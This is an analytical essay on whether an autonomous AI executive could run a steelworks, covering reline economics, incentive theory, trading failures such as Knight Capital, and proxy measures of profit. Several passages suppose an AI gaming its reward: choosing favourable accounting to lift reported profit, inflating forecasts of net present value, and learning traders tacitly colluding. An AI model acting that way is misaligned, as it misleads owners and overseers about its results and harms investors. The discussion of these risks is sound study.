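A blast furnace uses coke, a fuel made from coal, to turn iron ore into liquid iron. A lining of heat-resistant brick protects the furnace's shell but slowly wears away, and replacing the lining stops production for months. S&P Global (2021) reported that the German steelmaker Thyssenkrupp restarted its largest furnace in October 2021 after spending three months replacing the lining. The furnace had run for 13 years before that work.

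*Predicting Blast Furnace Reline Timing* (2021) explains that relining a furnace too early wastes money, while relining too late risks a run-out, in which the furnace's molten contents escape. ACCR, an Australian shareholder advocacy group, counted 62 blast furnaces at 13 steelmakers outside China that will need a decision on relining by the end of 2035, assuming that each lining lasts 20 years. ACCR cites Vogl, Olsson and Nykvist's *Phasing out the blast furnace to meet global climate targets* (2021) for the typical cost of a reline, about $300 million. The cost can reach nearly $1 billion.

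An executive with a worn furnace can also patch it, idle it, close it or change the production route, the sequence of processes that turns ore or scrap into steel. One route melts scrap in an electric arc furnace. Another uses natural gas or hydrogen in a direct reduction plant to remove the oxygen from iron ore without melting it, then melts the iron in an electric furnace. The choice largely determines what the company will buy for decades. Agora Energiewende (2020), a German think tank, gives technical lifetimes of 50 to 70 years for major plant in steel, chemicals and cement, with blast furnaces relined every 20 years.

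New plants take years to build. Haas (2026) reports an estimate of at least three years for a new electric arc furnace (*Delayed UK EAF investments could miss demand window*). Nippon Steel announced one in Slovakia in September 2026 and expects to start it in 2030 (EUROMETAL, *Nippon Steel decides to build new EAF in Slovakia*, 2026). Thyssenkrupp began work on a €3 billion direct reduction plant in Duisburg in February 2024 and planned to open it in 2027, but engineering problems have delayed the opening to 2029 (EUROMETAL, *thyssenkrupp postpones commissioning of Duisburg DRI plant to 2029*, 2026).

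Other decisions depend on the choice of furnace. A company that melts steel with electricity needs a long contract for cheap power. Managers must decide every year how much to spend on maintenance, and they negotiate with unions over jobs and pay at a plant that may be about to change completely.

### The Middletown furnace

The American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs reversed its plans for one furnace within two years. In September 2024, it said it was going ahead with replacing the blast furnace at its works in Middletown, Ohio, with a direct reduction plant and two electric melting furnaces. It expected to spend about $1.3 billion by 2029, after subtracting the cost of repairs it would avoid on the old equipment, and it was negotiating a federal grant of up to $500 million. The new plant was supposed to cut costs by $150 a ton, or $450 million a year, which would have repaid the company's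 outlay in about three years.

By June 2025 the chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, was telling reporters that he would not have hydrogen when the project needed it. "Without hydrogen, the entire thing falls apart," he said in *Cleveland-Cliffs hydrogen-based steel project set to die* (Dabbs, 2025). In August 2026 the company announced that it would rebuild the coal-based furnace instead (Cleveland-Cliffs, 2026). The new project costs $1 billion, including a plant to generate electricity from the furnace's waste gas, and the Department of Energy is due to pay half. The company plans to finish the furnace in the first quarter of 2030. When it announced the project, Ohio's environmental regulator had not yet decided on an air pollution permit, according to WYSU's *Cleveland-Cliffs announces $1B project in Middletown, dropping original hydrogen-based plan* (2026).

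Hydrogen may not be the whole explanation. The 2024 plan allowed the company to run the new plant on natural gas alone, which would still have cut the carbon intensity of its ironmaking by more than half. The presidency also changed hands between the two announcements, and the new administration was willing to spend the grant on a coal-based furnace. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

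It will also take a long time to find out whether the reversal was wise. If the new lining lasts 20 years, the furnace will run until about 2050. Hydrogen could become cheap halfway through that period and make the original plan look right.

### Profit comes late

An invented investment shows what a short horizon does to decisions like these. A steelmaker spends €1,000 million on a plant, in equal parts at the end of years 1, 2 and 3. The plant then earns €150 million a year in cash for 20 years. The company could earn 8% a year elsewhere, so it divides each sum by 1.08 for every year it has to wait. The net present value is the total of the discounted receipts minus the total of the discounted costs:

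cost = 333.3 × (1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³) = €859 million

receipts = 150 × 9.818 ÷ 1.08³ = €1,169 million

The figure 9.818 is the present value of one euro a year for 20 years, discounted at 8%. The plant is therefore worth about €310 million more than it costs, and the company should build it.

A program that ignored everything after year 5 would count only two years of receipts, worth €212 million, and reject the plant because its value would come out at −€647 million. It would also reject any other plant with the same cost and timetable that earned less than €607 million a year, which is four times what this plant earns.

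| Case | Net present value (€ million) |
|---|---|
| As planned | +310 |
| Cash flows after year 5 ignored | −647 |
| Plant starts two years late, with the same spending | +143 |
| Plant earns €100 million a year | −80 |
| Discount rate of 12% | −3 |

A two-year delay like Thyssenkrupp's would cut the gain by more than half. Even if all goes to plan, the discounted receipts don't exceed the cost until year 15, whereas a market maker can check a quote against the mid-price a second later.

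### The knowledge is local

One share in a company is the same as any other, and a program that can quote one stock can usually quote hundreds. Steelworks differ much more, and a data feed would not include the facts that mattered at Cleveland-Cliffs' Middletown works. The company based its plan on ore pellets from its own mines, which suited the proposed plant. Its customers there are carmakers, who need a quality of steel that too much scrap would spoil. The site also had enough room to build the new plant beside the old one without stopping production.

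ArcelorMittal, a steelmaker based in Luxembourg, made opposite decisions in two neighbouring countries. In 2021 it announced that it would move its works in Bremen and Eisenhüttenstadt to direct reduction and electric furnaces. In February 2024 the German economy ministry, BMWK (2024), expected the new plant to be running in 2026. That November, ArcelorMittal said it could not yet make a final decision. Its plans had assumed that it could use natural gas until hydrogen became competitive. But hydrogen was developing very slowly, gas-based production was not competitive in Europe either, and few customers would pay extra for cleaner steel.

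ArcelorMittal cancelled the German projects in June 2025. They would have cost €2.5 billion, of which the government had offered €1.3 billion (AFP, *ArcelorMittal stops 'green' steel projects in Germany*, 2025). The subsidy required construction to begin that month (Argus Media, *ArcelorMittal halts DRI-EAF projects in the EU*, 2025), so the company could not simply put off the decision again.

Meanwhile, ArcelorMittal kept working on an electric arc furnace in Dunkirk, France. Wrede (2025), in *ArcelorMittal's pullout plunges German green steel in doubt*, reports that the company preferred countries where it could count on cheap electricity, and Dunkirk is close to a nuclear power station. ArcelorMittal (2026) confirmed the €1.3 billion project in February 2026, with a start planned for 2029. It cited a long-term power contract with the French utility EDF, proposed EU limits on steel imports,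 and proposed reforms to the EU's charge on the carbon in imported goods. Making that decision well required knowledge of French power contracts and European trade policy as well as furnaces.

An AI agent would struggle more with the lack of practice than with the lack of local knowledge. It can read contracts and engineering reports, and it can question the people who run the furnace. But those 62 relining decisions are spread over a decade and 13 companies, while Virtu made that many trades about every two seconds in early 2014, even averaged over a 24-hour day. With so few results to learn from, a steel executive has to rely mostly on reasoning and other people's experience.

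### One result, many causes

In the third quarter of 2026, ArcelorMittal's European business earned $548 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, down from $697 million in the second. The Russian trade journal Metallurgichesky Byulleten (2026) attributes the drop to lower shipments of long products, such as bars and beams, and to material costs rising faster than selling prices. Long-product shipments fell from 2 million tonnes to 1.72 million, and the journal describes the mismatch between costs and prices as temporary. The new import limits had meanwhile begun to help sales of flat products.

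A furnace that earned €150 million a year would raise one quarter's profit by roughly a third of that $149 million swing. To find its contribution in the accounts, an analyst would have to remove the effects of steel prices, ore prices, imports and the season, and guess what the company would have earned with a different furnace. When brokers evaluate execution algorithms, they get around a similar problem by averaging over many orders, but a steelmaker builds too few similar furnaces to do the same.

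Dividing the credit between people is just as hard. The chief executive who approves a furnace may leave before it opens, and several successors will run it. One may cut maintenance, another may sign a good power contract, and a government may impose a tariff that helps them all. A board trying to separate skill from luck gathers evidence slowly, because big decisions come only once every few years.

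### Plant has no quoted price

Unlike a trader, who can close a position at a public price, a steelmaker has to find a buyer for its assets, and there may be only a few. A half-built furnace would be even harder to sell. *Cleveland-Cliffs Sees Much Stronger Second Half, More Growth Into ’27* (De Lombaerde, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's executives said they were less likely to sell more of its assets because the bids had been lower than they wanted.

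When a company can't undo an investment, it may do better to wait, even if the investment looks profitable today. Suppose the invented plant is equally likely to earn €200 million or €100 million a year, depending on a tariff decision next year. If the company builds now, it will either gain €700 million or lose €80 million, for an average gain of €310 million. If it waits a year and builds only if the decision is favourable, it has an even chance of gaining the same €700 million, but one year later. That chance is worth €324 million today, so waiting is slightly better. If the company could always sell the plant for what it had cost, it would have much less reason to wait.

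This may help explain why steelmakers often postpone projects. The Czech company Třinecké železárny has delayed an electric arc furnace from 2028 to 2030 at the earliest. It blamed too little public support, uncertainty over EU policy and a poor steel market (Silva, 2026, *Trinecke Zelezarny postpones EAF project to 2030 at earliest*). Two of those three conditions could be quite different in a year or two. If a program were scored on this quarter's profit, its score would not reflect whether the delay was wise.

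Without a quoted price, yearly profit also depends on accounting choices. A company spreads the plant's €1,000 million cost over the years it expects the plant to last, which is called depreciation. If the accountants expect 20 years, they deduct €50 million a year and report a yearly profit of €100 million. If they expect ten, they deduct €100 million a year and report €50 million for the first decade, then €150 million a year for the second. The plant makes the same steel and brings in the same cash before tax in both cases.

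Executives can also raise reported profit in later years by writing down the value of a plant. After ten years of 20-year depreciation, the hypothetical plant has a book value of €500 million. If a new chief executive values it at €250 million instead, the company immediately reports a €250 million loss. Depreciation then falls from €50 million to €25 million a year, and annual profit rises from €100 million to €125 million for the rest of the plant's life. Auditors and accounting rules limit such choices, but the valuation still depends on judgement rather than a market price. A machine rewarded for reported profit would therefore have a reason to look for favourable accounting assumptions as well as better ways to make steel.

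### Rewarding only the part that can be measured

An owner could respond by rewarding whatever can be measured soon, such as tonnes produced or cash earned this quarter, and hoping that other results follow. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can do harm. In their model, an employer hires someone to do several tasks and offers a salary plus a bonus tied to measured results. The employee dislikes effort and risk, and chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employee would do some work on every task even without a bonus. But effort on one task can make it harder to put effort into another, because time and attention are limited.

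Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1, which is output this quarter. Task 2 is looking after the furnace. The best bonus rate is then

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly effort on each task becomes more costly as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. r is the employee's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. More noise lowers the bonus, because a cautious employee wants compensation for pay that depends on luck.

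The top line compares the gain in output from the bonus with the loss in care of the furnace. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 on output and 3 on care, and set C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5. The top line is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The best bonus is below zero, so any positive bonus for output makes the company worse off. With a bonus rate of 1, effort on output rises by 1.33 and effort on care falls by 0.67. The company gains 1.33 from the extra output and loses 2 from the neglected furnace.

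An employer in this position may do best to pay a flat salary and reward neither task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) repeats Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a school that might pay teachers a fixed salary to avoid "teaching to the test", and applies the same reasoning to the reward functions that designers write for AI systems. Designers may think of fetching coffee as one task, when they also want the machine to avoid hurting anyone in the break room. For a self-driving car, they can easily reward a quick and legal journey, but the small courtesies that keep traffic moving are harder to reward.

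An autonomous executive would not get tired, but it would still have to divide a limited budget, limited furnace hours and the time of a limited number of engineers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a system with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things its owner values. Under certain conditions, pushing the reward ever higher drives the owner's overall benefit as low as it can go, because the system keeps taking resources from whatever the reward leaves out. The owner does better by correcting the reward as the work goes on. That is practical if the neglect shows up within days, but neglect of a furnace lining may take years to show.

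### Baker's measure of distortion

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) shows how much an owner loses by rewarding the wrong mix of things. Let a₁ and a₂ be the effort an executive puts into output and into the furnace. The value to the owner is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the performance measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The executive's cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit is harder than the last. To isolate the effect of the measure, assume the executive doesn't mind risk.

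If the owner pays b for each unit of the measure, the executive keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is

b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

where f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂. The best rate is b = (f·g)/(g·g), which gives a surplus of (f·g)²/(2g·g). In the ideal case, the executive would choose efforts equal to f and the surplus would be ½(f·f). Dividing one by the other gives cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g if both are drawn as arrows. Only the angle matters, because the owner can make up for a measure that is too large or too small by changing b.

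With f = (1, 3) and g = (1, 0), looking after the furnace is worth three times as much as output, but the measure leaves it out. The ideal surplus is 5, and the owner can get at most 0.5, or 10% of that, by setting the reward rate at b = 1. A stronger reward lowers the surplus to zero at b = 2 and to −1.5 at b = 3, because the executive puts far more effort into output than the output is worth.

| Value f | Measure g | Angle | Best share of the ideal surplus |
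|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 72° | 10% |
| (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 27° | 80% |
| (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 8° | 98% |
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 6° | 99% |

The bottom row resembles market making. Trading profit over the next few minutes covers nearly everything the owner wants from a quote, and leaves out only small items such as a slight increase in the risk of a rare disaster. If that risk were large, the angle would be large too. The top row shows how the sceptics see a steelworks run for quarterly output.

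The middle rows are more encouraging for anyone who wants to automate a steelworks. An owner who can measure the state of the furnace even crudely, and gives it a third of its proper weight relative to output, gets 80% of the ideal surplus. *Predicting Blast Furnace Reline Timing* describes how engineers tracked the thickness of a furnace lining for years and correctly predicted that it would need replacing in 2019, so a steelmaker could reward output and lining thickness together. It would still need some idea of f, the true value of each task, to choose the weights, and it would have to find similar measures for worker morale, customer loyalty and everything else that pays off late.

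*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the work of Baker and of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI agents, and argues that the structure of an AI agent's performance measure is unusually transparent. The designers of an autonomous executive might be able to read that structure from their own reward function and look for gaps before switching the system on, whereas a board cannot inspect a human chief executive's motives in this way.

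### What a better objective would need

The argument is a good reason not to run a steelworks by the kind of fast score a trading firm uses, but it doesn't rule out other objectives. People run steelworks even though nobody can score their biggest decisions for a decade or more, so the job doesn't require a fast score. The difficulty arises when someone tries to apply trading's method to a steelmaker's profit.

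Net present value could replace the five-year score, but almost every number in it is a forecast. It covers the plant's whole life, ignores depreciation except where it affects tax, and gives the right answer for the invented investment, where the five-year score gives the wrong one. With some extra work it can also account for the choice to wait. But if the company raises its forecast of the plant's earnings by 10%, to €165 million a year, the net present value rises by €117 million before construction starts. A machine told to maximise forecast net present value could do so by making optimistic forecasts, and its owners might not find out for 15 years. They could have someone else make the forecasts, but those would be just as hard to check.

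Some forecasts do fail early enough to be useful. Germany aimed to have 10 gigawatts of equipment for making hydrogen by 2030, and Wrede reports that it had 0.066 gigawatts in February 2024. Anyone whose steel project depended on that target could see the trouble years before the plant was due to open. An owner could score an autonomous executive on many such intermediate predictions, including construction dates, power prices and customer orders. This would catch a careless forecaster much sooner, but it would be a weaker test of forecasts for the later years, which provide most of the plant's value.

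A listed steelmaker also has a share price, which changes all day and reflects what investors expect the company to earn far into the future. This is the closest thing a steelworks has to a trader's score. But investors can only price what they know about, and ACCR complains that many steelmakers don't disclose the condition of their furnaces or when they plan to reline them. An executive who skipped maintenance could raise reported profit, and perhaps the share price, long before anyone outside the company noticed the worn lining.

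Some forecasts are never tested. Cleveland-Cliffs predicted that its hydrogen-ready plant would save $450 million a year, but then decided not to build it, so nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

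## How much human contact trading systems really have

Enthusiasts and critics tend to describe trading programs as running without human involvement. Haldar thought high-frequency firms were already pure software. Allen (2020) wants much stricter regulation of financial algorithms, and writes in *Driverless Finance* that high-frequency programs trade at speeds "impervious to human judgment and interference".

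Trading systems operate without human contact only at the level of a single order. *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age* (Scopino, 2015) quotes a definition of high-frequency trading that sets the same limit, written by a working group advising the CFTC, the American futures regulator. Under that definition, algorithms make the decisions "for each individual transaction without human direction".

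People make the decisions that come before and after an order. At a market-making firm, they choose the strategy, the markets, and the program's risk aversion, maximum position and capital. They study its markouts, retune it, release new versions and decide when to switch it off. Software does some of this work too. Virtu's system, for example, freezes strategies automatically, but people set the limits that trigger the freeze.

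Virtu trades too often for people to approve each order. By its own figures, it made about 21,000 trades a day for each of its 151 employees in early 2014. If the whole staff had spent eight hours a day reviewing trades, each person would have had 1.4 seconds per trade, and even less per order, since most orders never become trades. Virtu has still added staff as it has grown, and now employs roughly a thousand people, partly because it bought other trading and brokerage firms.

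### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

According to the official account, the flash crash started with an instruction that people had chosen. Investors were already worried about European government debt, and a mutual fund group wanted to protect its shares against a fall. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes these details from a joint report by the CFTC and the SEC, the American futures and securities regulators.

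CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the 9% rule made the program send more orders when volume rose, so it sold faster as trading became more frantic. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had changed hands each minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes after 2:32 p.m., or roughly 2,700 a minute. Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb, since it also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts between themselves.

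Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade, in which each account had a code. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash of 6 May, these accounts together made about six trades a second and accounted for 34% of volume. The researchers compared, second by second, how the traders' holdings moved with the price. The relationship was the same on 6 May as on the earlier days, even while prices were collapsing.

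The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour did little to help a seller of this size. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders' programs, none of which had malfunctioned, sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought on the way down, and the price fell further.

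By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders in the order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to trigger when a chain of orders was about to move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded until an auction set a new opening price. The E-mini's price steadied and began to recover.

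Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from where those securities had started. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion of market value. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the one sell order explains. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. They also suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Another team found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

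On any of these accounts, people had most of their influence before the crash began. Someone at the fund group could have set a minimum price for the algorithm. Staff at the exchange had chosen the six-point threshold, and that choice probably did more good than anything a person could have done at 2:45.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how that system came to send millions of unwanted orders, starting with events nine years before it sent them.

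In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The code included a counter that stopped it sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

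The scheme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused switch reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without its counter, the code kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

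Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system went on trading while engineers looked for the fault. In trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

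Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Outside investors had to rescue the firm within days.

Gwern took Knight as an example of what happens when a firm cannot keep people in the loop. But Knight's staff had an hour and a half of warnings before the market opened and 45 minutes afterwards. They had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Neither the rule nor the check would have slowed any orders, so Gwern's argument about speed does not apply to them.

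Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices on a Monday morning and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Programs that learned to hold back

In the crash and at Knight, investigators could point to something a person had done or failed to do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a harm that nobody chose, though so far only in simulations.

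They study traders who know what an asset is worth and compete to profit from it. In a simplified example, two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares either buys raise the price for both by a cent. If each trader considers only its own profit, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by eight cents, and each makes $160. If both bought only 3,000, each would make $180. But a trader who expects the other to buy 3,000 can make $202.50 by buying 4,500, so the restraint is hard to maintain without an agreement.

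Dou and colleagues replaced these informed traders with learning programs. Each program keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each quantity it could trade, given the last price and the asset's last and current values. It updates the table with the profit it makes. At first it often picks quantities at random, but over time it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them that they have rivals. Across a wide range of settings, they still learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and made more money as a result.

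The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When prices clearly showed how the others had traded, the programs traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, which works as a punishment. In the example, a trader who deviates gains $22.50 once but loses $20 in every round in which both go back to buying 4,000, so two rounds of punishment make deviating unprofitable.

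When prices were too noisy for that, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade does poorly through bad luck, the program underestimates its value and stops making such trades, so it gets no new results to correct the error. When good luck makes the program overestimate a trade, it keeps making that trade and the error averages out. The remaining errors therefore favour caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

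The result may not carry over to real markets. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They say every program used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps this kind of coordination but isn't strictly necessary. Later simulations have had mixed results. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) report in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that learning traders in one follow-up sometimes inflated a bubble together and sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices steadier.

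In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement or wrongful intent. The objection matters legally, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, but the name makes no difference to an investor who trades at a worse price.

If this happened at a real firm, its managers would have chosen the learning method and the reward. They would then see a program making good profits with modest orders, and would have little reason to intervene.

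### What each control can stop

Knight broke SEC Rule 15c3-5, which had been in force for a year. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. The controls must catch orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a set credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

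In 2011 Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked, and concluded that the firm met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error in the certificate. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

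The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and covers in more detail how firms build and release their programs. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its release. When the algorithm is first released, the firm must limit, among other things, the number of orders it places and the size of its positions. The firm must also have a monitoring system that raises alerts within five seconds of a problem and a kill switch that cancels all the firm's outstanding orders at once. These rules address much of what went wrong at Knight, which had no written procedure for releasing code on its router and no clear instructions for shutting it down.

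Exchanges can also halt trading themselves when every firm's orders look reasonable but the market as a whole is failing. In 2010 the American market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading only if the Dow fell 10%, and the fall in the flash crash was slightly smaller. The exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, except late in the session. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Individual shares also have a price band that moves with recent trades. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

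After a trade is made, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it collects collateral from its members in case one of them cannot pay. This protects the people on the other side of a mistaken trade, but it did not reduce Knight's own loss, which the firm had to cover itself.

These controls probably wouldn't catch the programs that Dou and colleagues simulated, which would stay within their limits, trade at plausible prices and not set off a circuit breaker. To catch them, a regulator would have to compare trading across several firms and know which algorithm had sent each order. Scopino proposed an identification scheme for trading algorithms in 2015. India's securities regulator moved toward such a scheme in February 2025, when it told brokers to register the algorithms that small investors use and to tag their orders, which lets an exchange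 block a single algorithm.

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, extended its work on machine learning to AI agents in a 2025 report and found gaps in how firms govern them. Aldridge and Krawciw agree with the finding but complain that IOSCO did not offer a design firms could put into practice.

### How far AI agents trade by themselves

Older trading algorithms mostly carried out decisions that people had made. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a first wave of automation that replaced the clerks who handled orders, and a current wave of agents that can search, negotiate and pay with little or no human involvement. An agent that reads the news, forms a view and picks a trade has taken over work that trading firms used to leave to people.

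Firms seem cautious about letting agents trade on their own. Gong reports that financial institutions are trying out AI for research, document analysis and surveillance, while autonomous trading is only moving from prototypes to early use. He expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents advising people, watching for problems and carrying out trades within tight constraints. His forecast comes from a conceptual paper, not from data on what firms do, but it fits how firms have treated earlier algorithms.

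Whether the bounds would hold is less certain. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled said their firm had no working system for governing AI agents. Their respondents volunteered through LinkedIn, and people who worry about governance may have been more likely to answer. Their paper also gives firmer evidence from regulatory filings, in which only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy on governing it. Some of the other 51 may have policies they didn't mention.

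Ordinary controls are also designed for programs that keep behaving as they did when the firm tested them. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on an outside supplier's language model. If the supplier upgrades its model, the fund's trades may change even though nobody at the fund has changed anything. A position limit would still cap the damage, but the strategy would no longer be quite what the managers approved. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend reviewing an agent's reward as carefully as any other risk policy and monitoring its behaviour continuously for drift.

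### What the machines were trusted with

Algorithmic trading is a precedent for autonomous execution inside a firm that people run. The software did not choose the business, set its own limits or decide how much capital to risk. An autonomous executive would do all of those things, and trading firms have no long record of handing those decisions to software.

The trading record is also reassuring partly because of the kind of damage involved. Knight's failure and the flash crash did mostly financial harm. Knight's losses were visible on a screen within minutes, even if the staff could not interpret them, and the flash crash had largely reversed in little more than half an hour. In an industrial plant, damage can build up unnoticed for years and then kill people, as it did in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and that harm cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel trades.

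## What happens when a simple measure stands in for long-run profit

The owners of a steelworks can't wait 20 years to find out whether the person or machine in charge is running it well. They have to rely on a proxy measure, a number they can observe soon and use in place of long-run profit, and they usually choose this year's profit.

Reported profit can be a poor stand-in for long-run profit even if the accounts are honest. In an invented example, a new executive at a chemical plant cuts maintenance by €20 million a year, which raises the yearly chance of a €500 million failure from 1% to 6%. The expected loss from failures rises by €25 million a year (5% of €500 million), so on average the cut costs the owners €5 million a year more than it saves. But there is a 73% chance (0.94⁵) of five years without a failure, in which case the accounts show €100 million of savings and no loss. The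 chance of avoiding a failure for ten years is still 54%.

The board learns very little from those quiet years. Suppose the directors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the cut is harmless and leaves the annual risk of failure at 1%, and a 50% chance that it is dangerous and raises the risk to 6%. The chance of five years without a failure is 95% if the cut is harmless and 73% if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, after five such years the directors should still put the chance that the cut is dangerous at 0.734/(0.734 + 0.951), or about 44%.

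Promoting executives on their results makes the problem worse. If 100 executives at identical plants cut maintenance and another 100 don't, about 73 of those who cut it will have had no failure after five years, and each will be €100 million ahead of even the luckiest executive who didn't. A company that promotes the executives with the best five-year profits will therefore promote only those who cut maintenance. A company with 200 plants could spot the danger within a year or two, because the plants with less maintenance would have about six failures a year and the others about one. A steelmaker with four or five furnaces has too few to make that comparison.

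### Why managers inflate earnings

People have complained for decades that managers of listed companies make cuts like this on purpose. Many economists used to reply that investors would notice, so a company's share price would fall if it damaged its future to raise this year's profit. By the same reasoning, investors can gain from new equipment without holding the share until the equipment pays off. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that in ideal markets even the most short-term shareholders gain from a company's long-term investment.

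Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can harm their companies even if they never fool anyone. In his model, earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a passing part. Investors see only the total and must guess how much of it will last. A manager can secretly add b to this year's earnings by giving up c(b) next year, for example by spending less on customer service. The first euro added costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return investors require, and each further euro costs more, so the company is worth most when b is zero.

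But the manager also cares about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell a fraction π of their shares this year. Let α be the part of an unexpected rise in earnings that investors expect to last. An extra euro of earnings then raises the value of the company by α/r, because investors expect α more every year from now on. The manager keeps adding to earnings until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

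where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last euro added. If π is zero, the manager does no harm. Suppose instead that r is 10%, α is 0.5 and π is only 2%. An extra euro of earnings then adds €5 to the company's value, and the right-hand side comes to about 1.23. The manager will turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 23%, although investors would be happy with 10%.

Investors in the model expect managers to inflate earnings, so they subtract the usual amount from the reported figure and value the company correctly. If a manager stopped inflating earnings, investors would still subtract that amount and undervalue the company. Stein compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

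The argument applies only to spending that outsiders can't identify. Managers have less reason to give up a new factory, because anyone can see it. Maintenance is harder to see, so a steelmaker under pressure would be more likely to neglect its old furnaces than to cancel a new one.

### Whether companies really invest too little

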